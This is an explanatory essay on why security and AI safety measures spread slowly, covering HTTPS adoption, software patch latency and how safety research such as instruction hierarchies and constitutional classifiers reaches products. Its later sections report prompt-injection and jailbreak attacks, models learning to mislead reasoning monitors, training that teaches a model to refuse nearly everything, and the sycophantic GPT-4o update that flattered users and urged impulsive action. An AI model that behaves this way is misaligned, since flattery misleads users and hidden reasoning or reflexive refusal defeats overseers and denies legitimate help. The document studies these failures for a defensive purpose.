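HTTPS encrypts the traffic between a browser and a website and lets the browser check that it has reached the right site. A site needs a certificate to offer HTTPS. In 2015 the five largest sellers charged an average of $178 a year for a basic certificate, according to Aas and colleagues. Administrators often took more than an hour to install a certificate, and had to do so again each time it expired. A 2013 study found that only 45% of certificates on HTTPS servers were correctly configured.

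Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit service that Aas and several of the co-authors helped found, opened to the public in December 2015. It issues certificates free of charge, and software on the website's server requests, installs and renews them automatically. The founders believe the service had to be both free and automated to succeed. Another company had offered free certificates for non-commercial sites since 2011, but charged for cancelling them. Automation also makes it affordable to give away hundreds of millions of certificates. Hosting companies then built the service into their products, so many site owners got HTTPS without asking for it. One group of hosting brands accounted for nearly 34 million sites.

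In Google's Chrome browser, the share of page loads that used HTTPS rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020 and has since levelled off, according to Thompson and colleagues. Excluding private addresses, such as those of home routers and office networks, the current figure is 97% to more than 99%, depending on the operating system. Firefox data show lower figures, with a rise from below 30% to about 80% worldwide, and close to 95% in the United States, according to the Internet Security Research Group (2025), which runs Let's Encrypt.

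Free certificates can't explain all of the growth in encrypted page loads. In September 2019 Let's Encrypt accounted for only 3.7% of the new secure connections made by users of Firefox's test version, because people spend most of their time on big sites, which mostly used paid certificates. Free certificates brought HTTPS to millions of small sites, but much of the growth in page loads must have come from large companies that could always have afforded certificates. Pressure from browsers probably contributed, as Chrome, Firefox and others began to mark unencrypted sites as insecure, which made the weakness visible to customers.

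HTTPS also had an easier start than DNSSEC. Browsers already supported it, so a site that adopted it could immediately offer encrypted connections to practically all its visitors. The network effect mattered more late in HTTPS's adoption. While much of the web was unencrypted, a browser that stopped users at every insecure site would have interrupted them constantly, which is Bob's problem with unsigned email. Once HTTPS was widespread, browsers could be strict with the remaining sites without disrupting most users. In October 2026 Chrome began asking all users for permission before it opens an unencrypted public site for the first time. Nearly 95% of desktop users see no such warning in a given week, according to Help Net Security's *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (2026).

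### Which mismatches fit AI

Most AI safeguards, such as a filter that blocks instructions for a cyberattack, work on a vendor's own model even if no other vendor adopts them. Marks in AI-generated images are an exception. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that only 38% of popular image generators add adequate machine-readable marks, so a viewer can infer very little from a missing one. Shared safety tools are another exception, since a common format becomes more useful as more developers support it.

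For the other safeguards, the vendor's decision depends on what they cost and how much of the harm they prevent would otherwise fall on the vendor. Tests cost money to run, and a bad result can mean retraining the model. Filters run on every request and sometimes block harmless ones, which annoys paying customers. A vendor may also turn down a profitable contract because it considers the use too dangerous. The total cost is hard to calculate, partly because safeguards can delay a release and nobody knows what an earlier one would have earned.

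Adopting safeguards also takes deployers time and effort. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting of more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists. Developers who rent access to a closed model usually get some filters with it, but those who build on open models often have to assemble their own safeguards from tools that duplicate each other and don't fit together, which adds to development time. The tools also go out of date quickly because new uses keep appearing.

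A hypothetical example shows the effects of the externality and of competition separately. Suppose a safeguard costs a vendor $20 million and would prevent $100 million of expected harm. If only $10 million of that harm would fall on the vendor, it declines, even if it has no competitors. If lawsuits and lost customers would raise its share to $25 million, the vendor would gain $5 million by adopting the safeguard, as long as it had no competitors. But if it also expects to lose $15 million in sales to rivals that skip the safeguard, it would lose $10 million by adopting, so it declines.

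If all the vendors adopted the safeguard together, none would lose sales and each would be $5 million ahead. Users in the bootstrapping problem also gain by adopting together, but a secure network holds together once it is large enough, because anyone who leaves loses its benefits. A vendor that secretly dropped the safeguard while its rivals kept it would save $20 million, could win $15 million in sales and would suffer $25 million in extra harm, for a net gain of $10 million. An agreement between competing vendors therefore needs somebody to keep checking compliance, even after everyone has joined.

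A vendor's filter prevents much less harm if criminals can easily switch to an equally capable model without one, so the vendor has even less reason to add one alone.

### Does safety research slow only the cautious companies?

Some people who work on AI safety think that without regulation, competition could lead new safety research to make AI more dangerous. Their argument has four premises.

1. Companies with more capable AI improve it faster than companies with less capable AI.
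2. Companies that follow stricter safety standards improve their AI more slowly.
3. Reckless companies are more likely than cautious ones to cause a catastrophe.
4. Without pressure from governments, cautious companies adopt the safeguards that new research recommends and reckless companies mostly don't.

If all four claims are true, each new safeguard slows the cautious companies and lets the reckless ones pull ahead. A more reckless company may then lead than if the research had not been done. People who accept this conclusion want more money and talent to go into policy work.

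Being ahead plausibly helps a developer stay ahead, because investors favour the leader and better models can help build their successors. But followers can copy the leader, and François and colleagues described open models in 2025 as performing nearly on par with the leading closed ones. Followers' past success in catching up may be a poor guide if models take over more of the research, because the leader would then have the best research capability as well as the best product.

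The claim that caution slows a company down is weaker, as its proponents concede. Some safety techniques improve the product. François and colleagues mention a method of reading and adjusting a model's internal workings that improved results by 18% on a benchmark for truthful answers. Customers want truthful answers, so vendors have a reason to use such a method even without regulation. Other safeguards cost little once somebody has built them. Anthropic and OpenAI had the highest-scoring safety frameworks in Stelling and colleagues' assessment, and both are among the leaders in capability. This suggests that caution doesn't carry a large penalty, although successful companies may simply have more money for safety, and a good framework doesn't prove that a company acts carefully. Defenders of the claim can point to Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, after which the government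 designated the company a supply-chain risk.

If everything else is equal, reckless companies are almost by definition more dangerous. But a careful company with a very powerful model could pose a greater risk than a careless one with a weak model. Outsiders may also misjudge which companies are careful.

The fourth premise leaves out other pressures on a reckless company. François and colleagues say that where regulation is missing or unsettled, reputational risk is often a key reason to adopt safety measures. Business customers can refuse to buy, and victims can sue. But customers care most about harm to themselves, such as wrong answers or leaked data, and much less about an attack on a stranger's hospital. Victims who sue must trace the harm to a particular model. Fines can also be too small. California's maximum of $1 million for breaking a published framework would not change the vendor's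 decision in the $20 million example.

Optional safeguards can spread beyond the most conscientious implementers, as HTTPS did. No law required it of the whole web, and most site owners were not especially devoted to encryption. They adopted it when it became free and automatic, and when browsers began warning visitors about sites without it, which embarrassed the owners. AI has no close equivalent of the browser, which stands between every website and its visitors.

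The argument applies fairly well to research that shows the need for another month of testing, because such research makes being careful take longer. But research that cuts a test from a month to a day should have its greatest effect on companies that were unwilling to spend a month on it.

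## How fast known fixes reach running systems

Even an implementer that wants to keep its systems safe needs time to install each fix. Patch latency is the time between a fix's release and its installation on a particular running system. Computer security has the best records of this delay because scanners can usually detect whether a machine still has a known flaw.

Attackers can often use a flaw before any fix exists, so patch latency is only part of the time a system is exposed. *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026), a report by Qualys, which sells patching software, gives the example of a flaw in WinRAR, a file-compression program. Working attacks were circulating 110 days before the flaw became public, and organisations then took 137 days on average to fix it. Faster installation could have shortened only those 137 days.

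### The steps between discovery and installation

Usually somebody finds a flaw and tells the vendor privately. The vendor writes a patch and releases it at about the same time as a public description of the flaw. Other companies may have to build the patch into their own products and pass it on. The deployer then tests it, schedules downtime, and installs it. With automatic updates, the vendor controls these last steps too. Without them, the vendor can't make anybody install the patch, and deployers have to wait for the vendor and any companies in between to supply it.

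Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, the free software that many websites use for encryption. It let attackers read parts of a server's memory, which could contain passwords and encryption keys. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten et al., 2014) reconstructs how the fix spread. A Google employee discovered the flaw on 21 March 2014, and Google patched its own servers that day but did not tell OpenSSL's developers until 1 April. A security firm found the same flaw independently on 2 April. OpenSSL released a patch and announced the flaw on 7 April. A few large companies had received private warnings, but others whose products contained OpenSSL, such as Cisco and Ubuntu, learned of the flaw from the public announcement. The first attack attempt the researchers saw came less than a day after the announcement.

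Google had a 17-day head start, while most deployers had less than a day between learning of the flaw and facing attacks.

### Heartbleed's fast start and long tail

The most popular websites patched quickly. Only five of the top 100 were still vulnerable 22 hours after the announcement, and none of the top 500 were after 48 hours. At that point, 11.5% of encrypted sites in the top million remained vulnerable. The share fell steeply for about two weeks and then barely moved, reaching 3.1% in early June. The true figures were slightly higher, because a bug in the scanner made it miss some vulnerable machines.

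A few hosting companies accounted for much of the delay. Two days after the announcement, ten networks held more than half of all vulnerable servers but less than 9% of all servers that offered encryption. When several of these companies patched their machines on 22 and 23 April, the share of vulnerable servers worldwide fell from 4.6% to 2.6% in a day. As with DNSSEC, a few providers' choices mattered more than those of thousands of their customers.

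Three weeks after the announcement, Durumeric and colleagues began emailing the people responsible for the remaining servers. They randomly split about 4,600 contacts into two groups and wrote to one group nine days before the other. After eight days, 39.5% of the first group had started patching, compared with 26.8% of the group that hadn't yet received an email. Because the split was random, the emails probably caused this 47% relative increase. However, the researchers counted a contact as having started once it had fixed a single machine on its list. A couple of weeks after the second round of emails, both groups had levelled off at around 57%, so more than four in ten contacts had apparently done nothing.

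Operators whose machines were still vulnerable to Heartbleed probably already knew about the flaw. All 17 who answered a follow-up survey knew and had done something about it, but they had typically missed some machines or didn't control them directly. The sample is tiny and includes only people willing to reply, but the finding fits the success of the emails, which listed the specific vulnerable machines.

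The experiment left out printers, firewalls, cameras and other devices with built-in software because their owners probably had no way to patch many of them at the time. These devices made up 56% of the vulnerable machines.

Installing the patch didn't fully solve the problem either, because attackers might already have copied a site's encryption key. Experts therefore advised sites to replace their keys and certificates. Among the sites still vulnerable after two days, only 10% replaced their certificate within a month, and 14% of those kept the old key, which made the replacement useless. A scan for the flaw would have shown all of these sites as fixed once they installed the patch.

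### Verizon's figures for 2025

Heartbleed was famous, so organisations may have patched it better than they patch most flaws. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) draws on data from more than 13,000 organisations. It looks at flaws in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, the US cybersecurity agency CISA's list of flaws that attackers have used. Companies should have more reason to fix these than almost any others.

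Organisations fully fixed 26% of the listed flaws that scanners found on their systems in 2025, down from 38% the year before. They fixed another 58% on some machines but not all, and left 16% untouched. The median time to fix a flaw fully rose from 32 days to 43. The median organisation had 16 such flaws to fix, up from 11.

Verizon's 43-day figure is a median of medians, although the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* calls it a mean. Verizon counted the days from each flaw's detection to its removal from every affected machine, so one forgotten server can keep a flaw open for months after the company has patched everything else. It then took the median across each company's flaws, and the median of those results across companies.

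In other ways the figure makes patching look faster than it is. Companies hadn't fully fixed about three quarters of the flaws, and an open flaw has no completion time, so the median probably covers mainly the flaws they did finish fixing. The chart of completion times also covers about 10,600 companies, compared with roughly 13,800 in the chart of flaws per organisation, and the missing companies may be ones that didn't fully fix anything. Finally, the median of 43 days is counted from when a scanner detects the flaw, which can be long after the patch is released, so it isn't strictly a measurement of patch latency.

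Qualys, which supplied Verizon with over a billion records, counts each flaw on each machine separately. Among the cases that organisations eventually closed, the median time from detection to closure was nine days in both 2024 and 2025. The nine-day figure is compatible with Verizon's 43 days, because a company might patch most of its machines in the first week or two and need another month to reach the last one.

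### What a median hides

A simple way to turn a median into a curve is to assume that organisations fix the same fraction of the remaining flaws every day. With a median of 43 days, the share still open after t days would be

S(t) = 2^(−t/43)

About 95% of cases would still be open on day 3, the deadline a new US rule sets for federal agencies to fix some flaws. This is an idealisation, and real patching doesn't follow it closely. The table compares it with Qualys's data on the share of cases still open after CISA listed the flaw.

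| Days | Constant rate, 43-day median | Observed, 2024 | Observed, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 89% | 60% | 68% |
| 28 | 64% | 27% | 35% |
| 91 | 23% | 15% | 21% |
| 182 | 5% | 9% | 13% |
| 364 | 0.3% | 5% | 9% |

The levels aren't directly comparable, because Qualys counts individual machines and treats flaws that organisations fixed before CISA listed them as closed from the start. The difference in the curves' shapes is more informative. If organisations had fixed a constant share of the remaining flaws each day, at the rate that left 35% open on day 28 of 2025, only about 3% would have been open on day 91, but 21% were. Between day 280 and day 364, the open share fell by less than one percentage point. Organisations quickly patch the systems that are easy to patch, and those that remain often have no clear owner, run old software or can't go offline.

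A company could therefore shorten its median patch time without patching the machines that attackers are most likely to find still vulnerable a year later. A standard that sets a deadline should specify what share of systems must meet it and what happens to the rest.

Verizon and Qualys attribute the worse results in 2025 to volume. The number of cases in the Qualys data rose from 296 million to 527 million in a year, while the number of organisations changed little. Organisations closed far more cases than before, but the number still open at the end grew from about 11 million to 47 million. In each year from 2022 to 2025, they closed only 30–40% of cases in the first week. Verizon suggests that this rate might be a limit that no amount of effort will overcome.

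The largest sites all patched Heartbleed within two days, which suggests otherwise. But they had one notorious flaw to fix and some of the best engineers in the world. An ordinary company can probably handle one emergency quickly and still fall behind when it has 16. In that case, the number of people who can test and approve patches limits how fast the company can patch, and automating more of the work could raise that limit. Abbasi (2026) argues in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* that extra staff and tools won't close the gap and that companies need automatic patching, which his employer, Qualys, sells. The yearly curves don't separate companies that patch automatically from those that don't, so they don't show how much it would help.

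### Android's update chain

On phones that run Android, Google's phone software, several companies have to act before the user can install a security fix. *Security Metrics for the Android Ecosystem* (Thomas, Beresford and Rice, 2015) studied data from 20,400 Android devices. The phone's manufacturer has to combine Google's software with open-source components and with drivers, the programs that operate particular chips. Network operators may also help send out updates. A fix could stall at any of these companies, and most customers could not tell which one was responsible.

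Thomas and colleagues found that, on average, 87.7% of Android devices were exposed to at least one of 11 known critical flaws. They also devised a score out of 10, based on how exposed devices were and how well companies provided updates. Android as a whole scored 2.87. Google's own Nexus phones did considerably better than average, and scores differed widely between manufacturers and between network operators. Since these companies all started from the same basic software, much of the delay must have come from what they did after Google released a fix.

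A phone can be exposed to a flaw without being attacked. Google could block some harmful apps through its app store and a checking service on the phone, without waiting for the manufacturer to send an update. Thomas and colleagues credited these services with providing security. Such workarounds can be very useful when the full fix takes a long time to reach phones, although they don't remove the flaw.

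The researchers hoped that publishing scores would give manufacturers a reason to improve, because buyers could not otherwise tell which phones would get updates. In *Android Device Security Database*, Thomas (2020) expected that Android had improved by then and described a follow-up project to measure this. The 87.7% figure therefore shows how badly a long chain can perform, but it is not a reliable estimate for today's phones.

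### Why vendors and users delay

Writing a patch costs the vendor money, while its customers suffer most of the damage from an attack. The vendor may therefore be tempted to delay fixing a flaw that few people know about. Public disclosure makes delay harder. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. It also found that vendors responded faster to more severe flaws, and that open-source vendors were faster than closed-source ones.

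People who find flaws can press the vendor to fix them by setting a deadline, often 90 days, after which they will publish. But attackers read the announcement too. Durumeric and colleagues found no attempts to exploit Heartbleed before it was announced in the network traffic they examined, and nearly 6,000 afterwards. About two thirds came from a single service that people used to check whether sites were vulnerable, so the number of real attacks was much smaller. Disclosure does the most good when users install the patch promptly, and those who don't may end up worse off than if the flaw had not been disclosed.

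Users have their own reasons to delay patching. *Network Software Security and User Incentives* (August and Tunca, 2006) models a situation in which patching is costly and each unpatched machine makes attacks on others more likely, for example by helping a virus spread. A user deciding whether to patch has no reason to consider the harm to others.

A simplified version of their model shows how this works. Suppose patching costs each user 1, an attack costs an unpatched user 5, and the chance of an attack equals u, the share of users who haven't patched. At first nobody has patched, so each user expects to lose 5 and has good reason to patch. But as more of them do, the danger to the rest falls. Once only 20% are unpatched, each of these expects to lose 5 × 0.2 = 1, which is no more than the cost of patching, so they stop. The average cost across all users is

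(1 − u) × 1 + u × 5u

This is lowest when u is 10%. Users deciding individually therefore leave twice as many machines unpatched as would be best for the group. Each new DNSSEC adopter made adoption more attractive to the next, but here each user who patches gives the others less reason to patch, which might partly explain why patching slows well before everyone has finished.

August and Tunca compared four policies: leaving users alone, requiring them to patch, paying them to patch, and taxing use of the software. For software that a company sells, they found that paying users to patch worked best if both the security risk and the cost of patching were high. If either was low, it was best to leave users alone. Their model fits viruses that spread from machine to machine better than an attack aimed at one company, because the targeted company bears more of the damage itself, although its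 customers may still lose their data.

### The case for waiting

Installing an update immediately can be a mistake. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals. The update was meant to help CrowdStrike's software recognise new attacks and wasn't strictly a patch, but a patch can fail in the same way. For a hospital, a day without working computers may be worse than a small chance of an attack.

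Whether to delay a patch depends on the risk that it will cause an outage and the risk of an attack before it is installed. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a new patch will cause an outage costing $500,000, and that other users would discover the problem within three days. Waiting three days then saves $5,000 on average. If the chance of an attack through the unpatched flaw is 0.1% a day and an attack would cost $1 million, the delay costs about $3,000, so it is worth waiting. But if attackers start using the flaw widely and the chance rises to 1% a day, the same delay costs about $30,000.

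Waiting to install an update helps only if someone else installs it first and finds any fault. If every company waited three days, they would all discover the fault on the fourth day. A vendor can avoid this by sending the update to a small share of machines first and stopping if they crash. A large deployer can do the same within its own network. Staged release delays the update on most machines by a few hours or days but makes automatic updates much safer.

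Companies also have to choose which flaws to fix first. According to Qualys, attackers have demonstrably weaponized and can remotely exploit less than 1% of published flaws. In an analysis published by runZero (2026), another security company, Tod Beardsley, who used to run a vulnerability response section at CISA, considers it unrealistic to expect a large company to quickly fix every flaw on CISA's list alone. He recommends choosing by how dangerous a flaw is and how easily attackers can reach the affected system. A company that follows this advice will have a worse completion rate than one that starts with the easiest patches, but it may well be safer.

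Recent attacks are a useful guide to which flaws to fix first. Verizon's analysis of about 1,000 flaws over six years estimates how likely attackers are to use a flaw again within 30 days. That probability roughly halves once a flaw has gone 30 days without an attack, halves again at 90 days, and again at around nine months. After about a year, it is no higher than for a flaw that nobody has ever exploited.

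Not every patch can safely wait, though. Qualys examined 52 exploited flaws for which it had complete timelines, and attackers had used half of them before they were public. The true share may be lower, because these flaws were probably more prominent than the average exploited flaw. When a flaw is attacked this early, even a deployer who patches on release day does so after attacks have begun. Patching very late can still be valuable, because attackers keep using old flaws. Nearly half of the listed flaws with recent attacks were under attack almost every day, and 80% of this group dated from before 2024.

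### AI finds flaws faster than people fix them

Verizon's figures mostly describe a period before AI models became very good at finding flaws. In 2026, as part of Project Glasswing, Anthropic used one such model, Claude Mythos Preview, to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The flaws it found were in ordinary software, not in the behaviour of AI models. According to an early count by The Next Web, reviewers had confirmed 1,726 of the model's findings, including 1,094 of high or critical severity, but the projects had patched only 97.

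Anthropic later opened a public ledger of the flaws its models had found. In a critical review, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the people who maintain the software. By these numbers, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them.

The 4% is not comparable with Verizon's 26%, because Verizon measured whether deployers had fixed flaws on their machines, while the ledger tracks whether a patch exists. Some of the reports may have been only days or weeks old, and maintainers may have fixed some flaws without anyone updating the ledger. VulnCheck found many discrepancies in the data and noted that after five months Anthropic had published only a small fraction of its findings. The exact percentage is therefore unreliable, but the backlog is so large that bookkeeping probably doesn't explain all of it.

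Using AI to find a flaw may take little human work, but somebody still has to check that the flaw is real, write a patch that doesn't break anything else, and release it. Many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers. The Center for Internet Security argues that reports now exceed the capacity to deal with them, and says this has forced some programmes that pay for reports to close, including the one for cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data.

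The backlog also makes disclosure deadlines harder to use. A 90-day limit puts useful pressure on a vendor that has the staff to fix a flaw but would rather work on something else. A volunteer with fifty new reports may be unable to meet it, and publishing the flaws would help attackers without producing many patches. In an earlier review, VulnCheck noted that 168 of Anthropic's findings would reach the 90-day deadline within a month, and said that Anthropic's response would show how serious its commitment was. Anthropic could keep to its policy and expose users, or extend the deadline and reduce the pressure.

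Large vendors have sped up. Anthropic reports that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual, that Microsoft expects its releases to keep growing for some time, and that Oracle finds and fixes flaws several times faster than before. Oracle has moved from quarterly to monthly patches, according to The Next Web. Fixes arrive sooner as a result, but deployers have more to test and install. If Verizon is right that deployers had already reached their capacity in 2025, longer waits for testing and installation could offset much of the time that vendors save.

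More patches can make slow deployers less safe, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what the vendor fixed. A flaw that went unnoticed for twenty years then becomes a practical danger to everyone who hasn't installed the patch. AI may also help deployers test updates faster, but a hospital that can take its systems offline only once a month would still need a way to install the updates without interrupting its work.

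## From AI safety research to deployed models

A paper on AI safety is much further from use than a software patch, which the deployer only has to install once the vendor releases it. The paper usually describes a method that worked on one model in an experiment. A vendor that wants the method still has to build it into its own model, find out what it costs, and keep it working in the next model.

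### Five steps from a paper to a product

The vendor's engineers start by repeating the result on a model as large as the ones they sell. Many researchers work with small or old models because they can't afford anything else, and a method that works on those may fail on a larger one. One example is formal verification, which tries to prove mathematically that a model meets a safety condition. The International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio et al.) says these proofs don't yet scale to large models.

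Other methods might work at full scale but are hard to test. To learn whether removing dangerous material from the training data makes a model safer, for example, a vendor has to train a model on the filtered data. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes such experiments as expensive, error-prone and slow to give feedback. It sets out research priorities from a meeting of more than 100 people from 13 countries.

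The vendor then checks how the method affects the model's abilities and running costs. "Unlearning", for example, trains a model to forget a dangerous subject, such as how to make a pathogen. This can make the model substantially safer, but it also removes knowledge useful to biologists.

If the method passes, the engineers decide where to put it. They can train it into the model, so that the protection goes wherever the model goes. Or they can run something beside the model, such as a filter, which they can change without retraining but must pay to run on every request. This choice can determine whether the method works. For example, many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a vendor can monitor this text for signs of bad behaviour. But Bengio and colleagues warn that a model trained to produce harmless-looking reasoning can learn to mislead, which would make the monitoring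 useless.

The vendor tests the finished model before launch. A bad safety result reliably stops the launch only if the vendor has decided beforehand that it will. Otherwise the vendor weighs the result against many other considerations, most of which favour going ahead.

A safety training method needs upkeep. Developers have to train the same behaviour into each new model, often with new data, because the new model can do more and attackers have found new tricks. A technique can therefore disappear if the people who maintained it move to other work, even if nobody decided to drop it.

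### Learning from human feedback

Learning from human feedback began as safety research and became part of how companies make chatbots. People rank a model's answers. The company trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict these rankings, and then trains the first model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

OpenAI's alignment research aims to make models behave as people intend, and the company dates this work to a 2017 paper. It first applied the research to a product with its InstructGPT models. Some customers received an early version in January 2021, and OpenAI made the improved models the default for developers a year later, according to its *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022).

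The commercial case was strong. Human raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The extra training used less than 2% of the computing power and data of the original training. At first, it also made the models worse at some academic language tasks, an effect OpenAI called an "alignment tax". OpenAI noted that a technique with this effect is less likely to be adopted, and largely removed the problem by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training data.

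The safety gains were more modest. The new models made up facts less often and produced slightly less toxic text. They were not significantly better than GPT-3 at avoiding sexual or violent content, insults to protected groups or encouragement of abuse, though GPT-3 rarely produced such material in these tests. OpenAI also warned that a model that follows instructions better may be easier to misuse. The technique spread because it made models more useful, and some of the same improvements also made them safer.

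### The instruction hierarchy

A chatbot's input often mixes text from several sources. In an email assistant, the developer writes the standing instructions, the user types a request, and the emails can come from anyone. In an attack called prompt injection, an attacker can send an email with instructions to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and the assistant may follow them.

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained a model to rank instructions by their source. The developer's instructions come first, then the user's, and then anything the model reads on the web or receives from another tool. The model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction that fits the higher ones. For example, a car dealer's chatbot should switch to Spanish when a customer asks, but shouldn't agree to sell a car for a dollar.

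The OpenAI team made two kinds of training example. For instructions that fit together, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts, placed the parts at different levels, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For instructions that conflict, they mostly trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction.

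The team tried this on GPT-3.5 Turbo and compared the result with a similar model trained without these examples. Resistance to attacks improved by up to 63%, and by up to 34% for kinds of attack that the team had deliberately left out of training. General abilities stayed about the same. However, on two sets of tricky but harmless requests, the new model refused or ignored more than the comparison model did. The team expected powerful attacks would still succeed.

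The paper came out in April 2024. On 18 July, OpenAI released GPT-4o mini, which it said was the first model to use the method (*GPT‑4o mini*, 2024). The company told developers that the method made the model more reliable and safer to use in large applications.

The method has needed updating since. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes new training tasks published that March. When a judge model grades responses during training, it can make mistakes, and the model being trained may learn to score well by refusing nearly everything. OpenAI therefore used tasks simple enough for a short program to grade, such as answering only "yes" or "no" while a user tries to get the model to say something else.

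After this training, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini scored 95% on a test of conflicts between the system's instructions and a user's, up from 84%. OpenAI reports no loss of capability, and scores on science and mathematics tests held up. But the share of chats in which the model beat an older OpenAI model, o1, fell from 71% to 66%, and a score for how much people like its answers fell from 0.46 to 0.40. These drops are small, but a product team would notice them. The results come from an internal version of the model, so they don't show that customers got the improvement.

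AI agents read more kinds of text than chatbots did in 2024, so they may need instruction hierarchies with more levels. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes a method for training a model on five levels. According to the paper, no earlier published method uses more than three or four.

### Constitutional classifiers

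Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are separate models that check what users ask and what the main model answers, and block dangerous material. The company trains them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of what is allowed and forbidden. They are meant mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to answer almost any forbidden question.

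*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports tests in which the classifiers guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical weapons. People spent thousands of hours trying to break the system. In automated tests, it also held up against varied jailbreaks that the researchers had kept out of its training, including new attack strategies.

The classifiers raised the share of refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, in a random sample of 5,000 from Anthropic's own chat service. At that rate, a service with a million conversations a day would refuse 3,800 more of them. The classifiers also added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run the model, even after Anthropic reduced this overhead by building them from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

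Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with classifiers of this kind in May 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models that year because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help beginners develop biological weapons.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares several generations of classifiers and finds that a later one, built for production, is the most robust and uses the least compute, with an acceptable refusal rate. The researchers measured refusals on live traffic in the first week after deployment, which is better evidence than a sample of old conversations.

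The measure of robustness was the number of serious weaknesses attackers found per thousand attempts, since some versions had faced many more attempts than others. It excluded participants whose requests the classifiers hardly ever blocked, because these people were probably not attacking the system. The measure makes the versions easier to compare, but it doesn't adjust for the attackers' skill.

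### What the lags show

| Technique | First paper | First confirmed deployment | Lag | Where it was invented | What probably drove adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | June 2017 | January 2021 (early version); January 2022 (default) | 3 years 7 months; 4 years 7 months | OpenAI and DeepMind | People preferred the answers, and the training was cheap |
| Instruction hierarchy | April 2024 | July 2024 (GPT-4o mini) | 3 months | OpenAI | Developers needed applications that outsiders couldn't hijack |
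| Constitutional classifiers | January 2025 | May 2025 (Claude Opus 4) | 4 months | Anthropic | Tests could not rule out help with weapons |

In 2017 OpenAI had no commercial language model in which to use human feedback. It opened its first such service in mid-2020, and the early version of InstructGPT followed about seven months later. The dates therefore do not show that companies have become ten times faster at adopting safety research.

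Companies also decide when to publish. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the full paper on InstructGPT, came out on 4 March 2022, five weeks after the models had become the default. When the same company writes the paper and ships the product, a short lag between the two may only mean that it published the paper late.

The length of the delay also depends on the starting point. Wallace and colleagues cite a description of prompt injection from September 2022, 22 months before OpenAI released its first model trained with the instruction hierarchy. Most of that time went into finding a remedy rather than releasing it.

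All three techniques in the table were adopted, and a technique that was never adopted would have no lag to record. The table therefore shows that a company can adopt its own invention quickly when it wants to, but it can't be used to predict how long a typical safety paper will take to be adopted.

### The GPT-4o update

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. Researchers at Anthropic published measurements of it in 2022 and 2023. The cause was also fairly well understood. Models that learn from human approval can learn to say what people like to hear.

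On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

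OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy to an update that combined several changes, each of which had looked good separately. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

According to the account, the safety tests that could have stopped the launch mostly checked for direct harm by a malicious user. OpenAI also checked how its models answered questions about suicide and health, and tested whether its most advanced models could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. It had tests for deception and invented facts, but used them more to track progress than to block a release. It had no launch test for sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on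 the model, but this work had not become part of the launch process.

OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour looked good, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some of the expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they had not been asked to look for sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and launched the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

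The user trial was a poor check on this fault because OpenAI had trained the model partly on the same kind of user ratings that the trial used to judge it. A model that has learned to please people should score well on such ratings. The expert testers provided the most independent evidence, but their doubts were the hardest to quantify.

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, also explicitly discourages sycophancy. OpenAI had the rule, the research and the staff to apply them, but nobody had turned the rule into a test that could delay a launch.

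Such a test might not have caught the problem. Early research often measured whether a model agreed with a user's stated opinion or gave up a correct answer under pressure. A model could do fairly well on these measures and still encourage a user's anger. Managers might also have overruled a bad score, as they overruled the testers.

Companies have reasons to limit the number of tests that can block a release. Suppose a company has 20 of them, and each wrongly fails a good model 2% of the time. If the errors are independent, a good model has a 0.98^20, or about 67%, chance of passing all 20, so the company would hold up about a third of its good releases. Managers would soon get used to overruling the tests. The company could reduce this problem by repeating a failed test or asking experts to take a closer look, which usually delays a launch by a few days rather than stopping it.

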